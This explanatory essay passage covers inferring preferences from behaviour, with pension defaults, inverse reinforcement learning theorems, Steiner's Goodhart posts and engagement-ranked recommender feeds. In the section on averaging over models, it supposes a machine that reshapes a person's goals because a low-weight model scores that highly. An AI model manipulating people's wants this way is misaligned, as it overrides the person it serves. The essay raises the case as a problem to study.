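For the food company, Goldin and Reck estimate an average apparent cost of $2,028 for workers on $40,000. Forcing a choice is best if less than 8 per cent of this, or $162, is real. Above that, a 6 per cent default is best, which is also the default that the fewest workers opt out of. An earlier version, Goldin and Reck (2017), put the threshold at 6 to 9 per cent, or about $120 to $180. The journal article, Goldin and Reck (2022), keeps the main conclusion that nobody can identify the best policy without deciding how much of the apparent cost matters.

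A simplified example shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose every worker acts as if opting out cost $2,000, and a 6 per cent default leaves the average worker $160 worse off than her ideal rate would. For simplicity, we can ignore the few who opt out of the 6 per cent default.

| Share of the $2,000 that is real | Average loss if everyone must choose | Average loss under a 6% default | Better policy |
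|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $160 | Forced choice |
| 5% | $100 | $160 | Forced choice |
| 8% | $160 | $160 | Equally good |
| 25% | $500 | $160 | 6% default |
| 100% | $2,000 | $160 | 6% default |

Workers behave in exactly the same way in every row, so the employer can't find out which row she is in by watching them.

The employer can look for other evidence. Goldin and Reck point out that someone on $40,000 earns about $19 an hour, so a real cost of $162 would mean spending more than eight hours choosing a rate. They think this is too long, and that forcing a choice is plausibly the best policy. But some people find pension decisions so unpleasant that they would pay far more than their hourly wage to avoid one, and the employer also has to decide whether to count that dislike in full. Better evidence about what causes the default effect doesn't settle this either. Blumenstock and colleagues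 concluded that present bias and the mental effort of comparing savings plans explained most of the effect in their experiment, but an employer could accept this and still not know how much of the effort to count.

Bernheim and colleagues' assumption about procrastination amounts to a q of about 1 per cent, which in Goldin and Reck's analysis favours forcing a choice. Bernheim and colleagues recommended a 6 per cent default instead because they were mainly comparing defaults within the legal limits. Goldin and Reck also find that 6 per cent is best, whatever q is, when they consider only defaults of up to 15 per cent. So a policy can be the best of those compared under every model, and still not be best once another option is considered.

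The case for forcing a choice also assumes that people choose well when they have to. If workers would still save too little, a default that gets them to save more may be better. In Goldin and Reck's calculations, an average shortfall of about 7 per cent is enough to rule out forced choice, even if opting out has no real cost. Estimates of the share of Americans who save enough range from under half to over 80 per cent.

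### Minimising opt-outs

In 2003, Thaler and Sunstein proposed setting the default that the fewest people opt out of. An employer can find this default by experiment or with a survey, without any model of welfare. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell showed that the rule is approximately optimal under much weaker assumptions than earlier papers needed, provided that the burden of opting out is small and workers judge it correctly.

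To illustrate their reasoning, suppose opting out costs $300. Workers stay with the default if switching would gain them less than that. The loss from a wrong rate grows with the square of its distance from the ideal, so most of those who stay lose little, and their average loss is a third of the maximum, or $100. Those who opt out lose $300. Each extra person who stays therefore saves about $200 on average, so the best default is the one that keeps the most people.

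Now suppose that only a fifth of the $300 is real. Workers behave as before, so those who stay still lose $100 on average, but those who opt out lose only $60. The employer should then want more people to opt out. In a revised version, Bernheim and Mueller-Gastell (2021) show more generally that the best policy can switch from minimising opt-outs to maximising them when less than a third of the apparent cost is real. They also show that this reversal doesn't happen when costs are small and many workers share exactly the same ideal rate, as they do at a match cap, because those workers lose nothing by staying.

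The rule also needs adjusting if people who want to save little find opting out especially hard, because the employer then has to give some workers' opt-outs more weight than others'. In the 2020 simulations, which included such cases, the unweighted rule still achieved at least 87 per cent of the possible gain over a zero default.

In those simulations, the employer can also correct workers' bias by fining those who stay at the default and paying the money back to all workers as a bonus. Suppose opting out really costs $100 but workers give its benefits only half weight, so they switch only for a gain of $200. A fine of $50 makes them switch for a gain of $100, as they should. The employer can then minimise opt-outs, as she would if there were no bias. But to set the fine, she has to decide that workers are biased and know how large the bias is. The fine also works only if the cost of opting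 out comes from the paperwork. If the hard part is thinking about retirement, workers can avoid the fine by writing down any number other than the default.

### Choosing without knowing the model

Reporting the best policy for each model, or for each value of q, has a clear advantage over a single recommendation because employers can see what they would have to believe to accept each policy. Choukhmane is similarly explicit about his assumptions, concluding that automatic enrolment improves welfare if the policymaker is paternalistic or strongly favours redistribution. Both approaches still require a value commitment, but they leave it to whoever uses the results.

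An employer who matches contributions and has ruled out forcing workers to choose can set a 6 per cent default without deciding whether they are busy, procrastinating or inattentive. She can't do this if she thinks the default itself changes how much they want to save.

When the models disagree, the planner needs a way to choose a policy without knowing which model is right. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2024) argues that planners rarely know enough about people's preferences and mistakes to find the best policy, and suggests criteria for acting on partial knowledge. One is to average over the possibilities. Goldin and Reck do this, treating every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and get an expected loss of 2.3 per cent of earnings from forcing a choice and 0.4 per cent from the 6 per cent default.

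Another criterion is minimax regret, which means choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available policy. In the $2,000 example, an employer who sets the default does at most $160 worse than if she had forced a choice, and that happens if none of the cost is real. If she forces a choice and all of the cost is real, she does $1,840 worse than if she had set the default, so by this criterion she should set the default.

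This depends on allowing that all of the $2,000 might be real. Suppose she is sure that at most a tenth of it is real. Forcing a choice then costs workers at most $200, which is $40 worse than the default, while the default can still be $160 worse than forcing a choice. By the same criterion, she should now force a choice. She has to decide which values of q to rule out before she can use the criterion, and her workers' choices don't rule out any of them.

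## Inferring a reward from behaviour when rationality is unknown

The employer in the pension example could see what her workers did, but not how much of the apparent cost of opting out was real. Engineers who want machines to learn people's goals from their behaviour face a more general form of this problem. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a program searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function that could explain it.

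Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they hoped to help scientists model human and animal learning, and to help engineers build machines that act successfully. One reason to infer a reward function rather than copy what people do is that it is often a much shorter description of their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that copying isn't enough when the machine has to outperform people or work somewhere new. For example, a car that has the driver's reward for speed and safety can plan a route on a new road, where copying the driver's turns from the old one would be no use.

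Ng and Russell's method treats the person as an expert and picks the reward under which the expert's behaviour earns clearly more than every alternative. Most researchers now use noisy rationality, in which the probability of a sequence of actions rises exponentially with its total reward. In both cases, the researcher assumes in advance how well the person chooses.

### Three explanations of a midnight snack

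Suppose Martin has a cake in his fridge. He eats some every night at midnight and never during the day. His policy π, the full list of what he does in each situation, is to eat cake at night and leave it by day. As before, a choice rule p and a reward function R fit him if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build three such pairs for any policy.

| Choice rule | Reward | How a robot should help him |
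|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the act with the highest reward | 1 for eating at night and for leaving the cake by day, 0 for anything else | Keep the cake within reach at midnight |
| Anti-rational: takes the act with the lowest reward | −1 for those same acts, 0 for anything else | Keep him from the cake at midnight and get him to eat it by day |
| Reflex: ignores the reward | 0 for everything | It makes no difference |

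At midnight, the rational Martin compares a reward of 1 for eating with 0 for leaving the cake, so he eats. The anti-rational Martin compares −1 with 0 and chooses the lower reward, so he eats too. The reflexive Martin eats because it is midnight.

A friend would give a fourth explanation. Martin wants to sleep well and lose weight more than he wants cake, but his self-control fails late at night. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair like this "reasonable", meaning it agrees with human judgments about rationality. All four pairs predict the same behaviour, so a forecaster can use any of them, but a household robot meant to help Martin has to choose between them.

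Their first theorem is more general. For every policy and every reward function, some choice rule turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a rule can ignore the reward and always produce the policy. Martin's snack choices are therefore compatible with a reward for owning as many umbrellas as possible. The second half of the theorem is that, for any choice rule that can produce the policy, some reward makes it do so. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a known environment, a finite set of actions and rewards between −1 and 1, but the important assumption is that the choice rule could be anything.

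Watching Martin for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what he would do in every situation. If he empties a hotel minibar at midnight, the observer can add that act to all three pairs. Two older ambiguities are less serious. The first is that doubling every reward changes neither behaviour nor the ranking of outcomes, so it does no harm. The second is that different rewards can make the same choices optimal. An observer who knows that someone chooses optimally can narrow down her rewards by watching her in enough different environments, but he can't do this if he doesn't know how well she chooses.

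The pairs in the table reward acts one at a time. An engineer might instead require a reward for outcomes, such as a good night's sleep, that stays the same in every environment. This excludes the first two pairs, but not the reverse of the friend's explanation, in which Martin wants to sleep badly and gain weight, and his choice rule flips the sign of every reward before applying the friend's rule. The two reversals cancel out, so this pair predicts the same behaviour as the friend's in every environment.

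Armstrong and Mindermann also give a lower bound on the possible harm, taken from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. If a helper can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its regret (its shortfall from the best policy) under some of them is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose a robot can either leave the cake out or lock it away, and each act is worth between −1 and 1 to Martin. A robot that always locks the cake away could have a regret of 2, the largest possible. A robot that tosses a coin to decide has an average regret of at most 1, and no other policy has a better worst case.

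### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists who have too many hypotheses usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Their argument relies on two inequalities:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a little

K(reflex pair) ≤ K(π) + a little

The first holds because running the program for p on the program for R gives π. The second holds because the reflex pair is just the policy with a reward of zero attached. Together they imply no pair that fits can be much simpler than the reflex pair. If the shortest description of everything Martin does takes a million characters, the reflex pair might take a million and thirty, and the friend's explanation can't take many fewer than a million. The same reasoning applies to the rational and anti-rational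 pairs.

The result assumes a programming language in which steps such as "run this rule on this reward" take few characters. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stood for the friend's explanation. That explanation would then be the simplest, but only because the designer had built it into the language.

The same assumption also implies that any pair and its reverse are about equally simple, since flipping both signs takes only a few characters. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether Martin wants to sleep well or badly.

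Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the friend's explanation is much more complex than the pairs in the table. They present this as a conjecture because "reasonable" has no formal definition. One reason they give is that a reasonable explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Another reason is that people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about Allais's lotteries after hearing an argument. Given this disagreement, choosing one explanation adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

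If the conjecture is true, simplicity counts heavily against the friend's explanation. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's chances for each extra bit of length, so one that is 100 bits longer starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely. If the conjecture is false, the explanations are about equally simple, so simplicity still doesn't favour the friend's.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the reflex pair remains among the simplest when running time counts as well as length. The other two pairs also remain among the simplest if the choice rule can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of the rule alone or the reward alone doesn't help either, since each pair in the table has one trivial half. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would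 allow mixtures of them, such as a Martin who acts by reflex on some days and rationally on others.

### Evidence from speech, brains and evolution

Speech is also behaviour and part of a person's policy, so these results apply to what people say they want. Martin says at breakfast that he wants help to stop. On the reversed explanation, he wants to gain weight and asks for help because he reliably works against his own aims. An observer who takes him at his word assumes that people usually know what they want and say what they think. This is a good assumption about most people, but it isn't safe for every statement. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their values vary with the order of the questions, and that people overlook their own biases.

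Brains may offer better evidence than behaviour, since two people can behave identically for different reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand is so strong that she loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think her cards will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, because he is so confident, that he has the tens. If Alice were a program, we could read the code and see whether it calls when the chance of winning is high or when it is low.

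Even then, we would have to know that a quantity in the code stood for the chance of winning, and nobody has labelled the quantities in a brain. To read Martin's wants from a brain scan, a neuroscientist has to assume that activity in some region amounts to wanting, and she may well have identified that region by asking people what they wanted.

Many biases may have been sensible responses to the conditions our ancestors lived in. A craving for sugar, for example, would have served them well if they rarely found any. But we can use this to fill in Martin's missing goals only if his goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which Armstrong and Mindermann say is certainly false. He may want fewer children than would maximise his fitness, and few of us would call that a mistake.

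The commenter Veedrac objected that the theorems compare abstract pairs, and don't show that simplicity fails to distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who pursues bad outcomes with perfect incompetence. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replied that a person's preferences are an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world. Dennett's intentional stance is for predicting people, while Armstrong's "preference stance" is for working out which of their wants to satisfy. An interpretation that suits one purpose may not suit the other.

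This is a pluralist conclusion, and Armstrong has to explain why the same interpretation so often seems to serve both purposes. We predict our friends better when we assume they have ordinary wants and weaknesses. He suggests that evolution gave us an "empathy machine" that makes this interpretation easy for us, though it would be complicated for an AI system that lacked one. Such a system could predict everything people do and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong writes that it "would not be wrong."

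Armstrong claims more here than his theorems establish. They show that behaviour and simplicity don't determine what Martin wants, but something else might. Mentalists such as Dietrich and List could accept every theorem and still hold that a state of Martin's mind determines what he wants. The poker example even supports their view, because it suggests that how Alice reached her decision is evidence of what she wants. Veedrac's objection therefore remains partly convincing.

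### Learning people's biases, or assuming them

Another strategy is to use tasks with a known goal to learn how someone chooses. Researchers could ask Martin to play a game for points, see how far ahead he plans, and use that choice rule to interpret what he does in the kitchen. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from demonstrations across similar tasks. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that they concluded this was difficult without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann describe what seems to be an early version of this work, which started by assuming that people are close to noisily rational and then adjusted the choice rule to fit their behaviour.

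Even when the goal is known, the researchers have to assume that Martin wants the points, and isn't trying to finish early or please them. They also assume that he chooses the same way in his kitchen at midnight as he does in a laboratory. Ghosal and colleagues' measurements of β depend on similar assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann recommend looking for a few simple "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or what counts as roughly rational that no observation could supply. They compare the problem to Hume's view that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without another premise. They argue that people must already share many such assumptions, because we often agree about each other's wants and mistakes even though the theorems apply to us too. A designer could assume, for example, that a choice was a mistake if the person regrets it the next morning.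 If she states this assumption openly, Martin can object to it. But it may still be false, since some people regret pleasures they were right to enjoy.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, assume more specifically that a person's demonstration can be reliable about some preferences and not others. In their example, a user showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee keeps it away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. A robot that treated the whole demonstration as reliable could misjudge how much that distance matters to her. Their robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, sets aside what it learned about the person, and asks her to choose between two movements that differ in their distance from the person. In simulations, this did up to 30.8 per cent better than the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions.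 The method assumes that a statistical test can find what she neglected, that a language model can tell which objects are irrelevant, and that her answers are more reliable than her movements.

### How much a wrong choice rule matters

Any model of how people choose will probably be imperfect. Hong and colleagues proved that a slightly wrong choice rule can lead to an inferred reward that is either slightly wrong or badly wrong.

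Hong and colleagues' pessimistic theorem concerns continuous actions, such as how thick a slice Martin cuts. For any observed slices and any assumed choice rule, there is a true rule that differs from the assumed one by as little as we like and makes the observed slices the most likely ones, yet the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest error possible. They construct the true rule by changing the person's behaviour only at the exact points in the data. Martin would choose almost as the observer assumes, except that he would be especially drawn to slices of 31.7 and 42.2 millimetres, the thicknesses the observer saw. They point out that real biases are probably not like this.

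Their optimistic theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each choice probability is a strongly concave function of the reward, for both the true rule and the assumed one. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate never makes her switch to vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

Here c measures how strongly curved the function is, and D is the average divergence between the true and the assumed choice probabilities. Halving D halves the bound, so a more accurate model of human choice should lead to better inferences.

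Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who overestimated their control over events or undervalued the future, and with ten human players of a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position of the landing pad shrank as the assumed choice rule came closer to how people played. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew that the players were trying to land and had to infer only where.

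A further difficulty is that D compares the two choice rules at the person's true reward, which the observer doesn't know. Suppose the woman at the lunch counter, who chose cake three times in four, really wants the fruit and has a β of −1. An observer who assumes a β of 1 infers a utility gap of 1.10 in favour of cake, and correctly predicts how often she chooses it. But at her true gap of −1.10, she would choose cake only one time in four under his rule, so D is about 0.55. If we assume that the gap is at most 1.10 in either direction, the theorem allows a squared error of up to 5.9. The actual squared error is 4.8, so the theorem holds, but the observer can't learn from her lunches that D is large. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward fits best once the true choice rule is known, and treat other ambiguities as a separate problem.

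If a machine acts for one person alone and is wrong only about how noisy her choices are, the mistake does little harm. It just changes the unit in which her rewards are measured, as in the lunch counter example. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this also holds for sequences of actions.

The observer may also lack information that the person had. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out that a good medical decision can look poor if the records omit something the doctor saw. Suppose Martin has diabetes, and a monitor wakes him when his blood sugar is low. Eating cake is then sensible, but an observer who doesn't know about the monitor may infer that he loves cake. Their method searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that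 would make the person's choices look optimal. This is useful when we have reason to trust the person more than the records.

### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

Most methods assume that people choose in the same way throughout, but a customer new to a bakery has to find out what she likes. Assuming that she has "no regret" isn't enough to recover her whole ranking. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves this with the simple example of someone who always buys cheesecake. She may like it far more than everything else, or she may like everything equally.

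The observer can do better if the shopper is noisily rational and learns what she likes quickly enough. He takes the logarithm of how often she buys each item and subtracts the average of the logarithms. With β set to 1, and purchases of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the inferred rewards are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. His average error shrinks as she buys more. He must know β, and her reward must stay fixed while she learns it, so he would infer the wrong rewards for Martin if each midnight slice made Martin like cake more.

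How far ahead people look also varies from moment to moment. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method learns one reward and several policies with different amounts of foresight, then estimates which mixture of policies best explains the decisions in each situation. On new episodes of the crossing task, it predicted 64.7 per cent of actions, compared with 54.9 per cent for a standard method. On new highway episodes, it predicted 71.8 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent.

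The reward this method learned was still consistent with the one from the standard method. The better forecasts seem to have come mostly from a better account of how people plan, not from a different account of what they want. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that many combinations of reward and planning can produce the same behaviour, citing Armstrong and Mindermann and later work by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate. To choose one combination, they assume that the same reward applies at every planning distance, and support this assumption with an earlier experiment on a different task.

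*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences and several kinds of imperfection at once. Language models played games where earning more could harm the other player or the environment. A low contribution to a common fund might mean that a model gives the other player's payoff little weight, looks only one step ahead, or discounts the future. The method assigns probabilities to combinations of these explanations rather than choosing one.

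Abels and colleagues gave these combinations starting probabilities that favour long-range planning and consistent choice. They also required β to be at least zero, which excludes the anti-rational explanation. Both are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and Abels and colleagues state them openly, so readers can ask how the results would change without them.

Abels and colleagues had instructed the language models to adopt 23 different sets of priorities, so they could compare their estimates with those priorities. In the three games, the correlations were between 0.87 and 0.92. But when the instructions were to care only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight averaged 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. The language models may not have followed the instructions in the latter game, or the inference may have gone wrong, and we can't tell which from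 their choices alone.

Without any instructions, the language models gave the other player's payoff about as much weight as their own in simple allocation questions, and almost none in the games. Anyone who thinks each model has a single set of true preferences would have to say which setting distorted them.

### Steiner's values without true values

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, thinks these methods are wrong to aim at recovering what the chooser really wants. *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner's series of five posts, starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what we care about once we optimise for it. For example, a hospital that rewards short waiting lists may get them by turning patients away. The law suggests that if a machine learns a slightly inaccurate version of our values and optimises hard for it, the inaccuracy could become disastrous.

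Steiner objects that this framing assumes a set of true values to compare the machine's version against. A person is a physical system, and anyone who wants to infer their preferences has to choose a model of them. In *Goodhart*, the last post of the series, Steiner argues that several accounts of what someone wants can fit the same facts, and that we needn't assume only one of them is true. We can compare inferred values only with other inferred values. Goodhart's law then becomes a warning that a machine may push the world into states where reasonable models of the same person conflict.

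To choose among models, Steiner would consult people's meta-preferences, including how they want others to model them. Martin may want his friends to treat his midnight snacks as lapses, or he may resent being treated as a patient. Steiner would also have machines be cautious about entering situations where the models no longer agree. This pluralism is stronger than the claim that a caterer and a doctor need different models, because it allows several models for the single purpose of finding out what someone wants.

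Steiner admits that the proposal is self-referential, and thinks that this is acceptable. A system has to interpret what Martin says and does to find out how he wants others to model him, and it needs a model to do that. Let f(m) be the model that Martin seems to want when the system interprets him through model m. A model endorses itself if

f(m) = m

Suppose model A infers Martin's preferences from what he says at breakfast, and model B infers them from what he does at midnight. At breakfast he asks everyone to hold him to his diet, so the preferences inferred with A support using A. At midnight he ignores the diet and anyone who mentions it, so the preferences inferred with B support using B. The result depends on which model the system starts with. For another person, each model might support switching to the other. If he tells people to judge him by his actions, A supports switching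 to B, and if he spends his evenings writing promises for others to enforce, B supports switching back to A.

The reversed explanation, on which Martin always works against his own wishes, also supports its own use. If he protests that he isn't like that, a system that starts from this explanation will take the protest as further evidence that he wants to be modelled that way.

Meta-preferences can therefore improve a sensible starting point but can't replace one. A system that begins with roughly the friend's view of Martin could learn that he regards Friday's cake as a treat and Tuesday's as a lapse. Steiner accepts that a system needs an initial state, and he lists how simple it could be as an unsolved problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems imply that a method that infers true values from behaviour also needs a starting assumption, so the circularity is no reason to prefer such a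 method.

One commenter on the series objected that Steiner's arguments show only that true values are hard to find, not that they don't exist. This seems right, since two models may fit everything we know about Martin even though there is more to know. But a designer who can't find Martin's true values still has to compare models, so the objection doesn't undermine Steiner's practical advice.

Another commenter suggested dropping the talk of models and saying that people have many preferences, which sometimes conflict. Steiner was happy with this rewording, but didn't think most of the models would resemble separate parties bargaining inside a person. The wording makes some difference to Martin, because he seems the right person to settle a conflict between his own preferences, while a conflict between models sounds like a problem for the engineers to solve.

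In the comments on *Goodhart*, Steiner wrote that he wouldn't trust his own judgment in situations that someone had picked because his judgments there were strange, and that a trustworthy AI system would avoid such situations. A commenter answered that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if we want AI systems to invent new technologies. Suppose a new drug could remove Martin's taste for sugar. Models that agreed about what to cook him for dinner may disagree about the drug, and withholding it is also a decision. Steiner's advice is good when the system would have to seek out strange options, but it doesn't help when the system faces them without looking for them.

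### Averaging over models

A designer who can't decide between models might average their recommendations. Suppose the robot in Martin's kitchen considers two.

| Model of Martin | Value of leaving the cake out | Value of locking it away at night |
|---|---|---|
| He wants the cake | 10 | 0 |
| He wants to sleep, and lapses | 0 | 6 |

If the first model has weight w, leaving the cake out is worth 10w and locking it away is worth 6(1 − w). The robot should lock it away only if w is below 0.375. Martin's behaviour can't determine w, because the two models predict exactly the same behaviour, and by Bayes' rule an observation changes the odds between two models only if they assign it different probabilities.

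Equal weights are less neutral than they may look, because the result depends on arbitrary choices. One is the unit of each model's utilities. With the numbers above, equal weights favour leaving the cake out by 5 to 3, but if we double the numbers in the second row, they favour locking it away by 6 to 5. Another is how the models are divided. Still using the doubled numbers, the designer could split the first model into one on which Martin likes the taste and another on which he likes the texture. If she gives all three models equal weight, leaving the cake out wins again, by 6.7 to 4.

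Weighting models by simplicity gives a model and its reverse about equal weight, because they are about equally simple. If the weights are exactly equal, the two models' rewards cancel and the average ranks no option above any other.

A model with a tiny weight can also decide the outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a machine that can change what a person does, and that assigns a small probability to him then really wanting whatever it made him pursue. Suppose this probability is 1 per cent. Leaving him alone is worth 5 on either model. Making him pursue a trivially easy goal is worth 1,000 if the new goal counts as what he wants, and 4 if it doesn't. Changing him is worth 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 4 = 13.96 on average, more than the 5 for leaving him alone, so the machine should change him.

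The designer could instead minimise the worst-case regret, as a planner might when setting pension defaults. In the original table, leaving the cake out has a worst-case regret of 6 and locking it away has one of 10, so she should leave it out. Doubling the second row raises the figure for leaving it out to 12, so she should then lock it away. This rule needs no weights, but it requires a common scale and a list of the models to consider.

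Steiner rejects averaging the models as if one were true and we just didn't know which. He thinks people's meta-preferences should determine how a machine settles such disagreements. The designer could do this by showing Martin the table at breakfast and letting him set w. But she also has to decide whether the robot should obey him if he comes down at midnight and sets w to 1.

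## Recommender systems: predicting clicks and inferring what people want

Social media companies already infer preferences from behaviour on a huge scale. They use recommender systems, programs that choose which posts, videos or products to show each person. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes the task on Twitter (now X), where about 42 million daily users write some 400 million posts a day but each reads only a few hundred. The system removes illegal posts, picks candidates, ranks them into a feed and inserts advertisements between them.

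### How a feed ranks posts

Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, like, share, reply or keep watching. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. One was lingering on a post for at least two minutes. In simplified form, such a system gives each post the score

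score = Σ w(k) × P(the user does k)

where k is a kind of engagement and w(k) is its weight. The company chooses the weights, and they can differ enormously. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, note that X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like.

Suppose a user, Hannah, has a 20 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. She has a 1 per cent chance of liking a post that insults her political party and a 5 per cent chance of replying to it. If a like counts for 1 and a reply for 27, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.47 and the insulting post scores 0.01 + 1.35 = 1.36, so the system ranks the insulting post higher.

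A company that only wants to sell Hannah's attention to advertisers needs only to forecast her clicks. If it also treats the forecast as evidence of what she wants, it assumes a choice rule in which people engage more with what they value more. This assumption applies revealed preference theory to clicks. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) objects that fast, emotional reactions make up a disproportionate share of the data, so the system mostly learns what people react to.

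### An impulsive self and a considered self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she was hoping someone would take it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right. The paper assumes the host means well, so any harm comes from a wrong model of the guest rather than from greed.

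In their model, a user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a considered self, which cares about how the time could have been spent. In a simplified version, only impulse decides whether Hannah keeps scrolling. If a feed holds her with probability h after each item, she sees 1/(1 − h) items on average. Each is worth v to her considered self and costs c in time, so the visit is worth

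(v − c) / (1 − h)

| | Feed one | Feed two |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of holding her after each item | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average number of items | 10 | 2 |
| Value of each item | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Time cost of each item | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of the whole visit | −3 | +1 |

Feed one gets five times as much engagement, so a platform that ranks feeds by engagement will choose it, although it leaves her worse off.

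In the full model, the considered self has some control. It decides whether to open the app at all, and it can leave whenever an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. Let q be the chance, after each item, that Hannah still wants more on reflection, and p the chance that an item pulls her on to the next one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". If W is what she could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes, then

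average length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The second term in each formula covers the items she watches after she has had enough. Hannah foresees all this on average, and stays away if a visit would do her more harm than good. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, making the content more moreish has these effects:

| p | Average items per visit | Value of a visit to her |
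|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

If a platform tries increasing values of p, engagement climbs steadily and then collapses. If it chooses 0.8, the value with the most engagement, her visits are worth nothing to her. Something similar to the collapse happens on real platforms, where the people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

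More data on the length of Hannah's visits wouldn't reveal the problem sooner, because swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of visit lengths unchanged. Her visits average five items both when p = 0.5 and q = 0.75 and when p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, but they are worth 7 to her in the first case and only 1 in the second.

Other behaviour can help separate the two cases. The content is probably moreish if visits get longer but fewer people come, or if many users leave as soon as the app suggests a break. Both inferences depend on the model's assumptions that the considered self decides whether to visit and that a break returns control to it.

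Moreishness isn't always bad in this model, because the content that grips people may also be the content they value most. Engagement can also mislead when impulse plays no part. For example, a user who wants to fix a tap may watch six long videos when a single short video would have shown her how. Engagement is a good guide to welfare if little of the content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, but a platform can't learn from engagement alone whether its content meets those conditions.

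### The inversion problem

The same three researchers and the economist Jens Ludwig later argued in *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig et al., 2023) that this difficulty affects most algorithms that learn from human behaviour. They distinguish predicting what someone will do from inferring the mental state behind it. They imagine a "smart pantry" that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. He can't resist Doritos, so he has always kept only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects how fast he eats them and orders large bags. It predicts his eating very well, but better predictions would only make him worse off.

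They compare behaviour to a submarine's sonar echoes. To calculate a distance from an echo's delay, a navigator needs to know how fast sound travels through the water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Similarly, a platform needs a psychological model to infer preferences from clicks.

Engineers already do part of this inversion routinely. People click on the top search result partly because it is at the top, so engineers used eye-tracking studies to measure the effect and correct for it. An audit of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues suggests that the news feed needs further correction. The feed ranked posts by friends of another race or religion lower, even after the researchers allowed for how interested users were in the posts. Users showed no such bias when asked how much they wanted to see those posts. The algorithm that suggests new friends didn't show the bias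 either, and people choose friends more deliberately.

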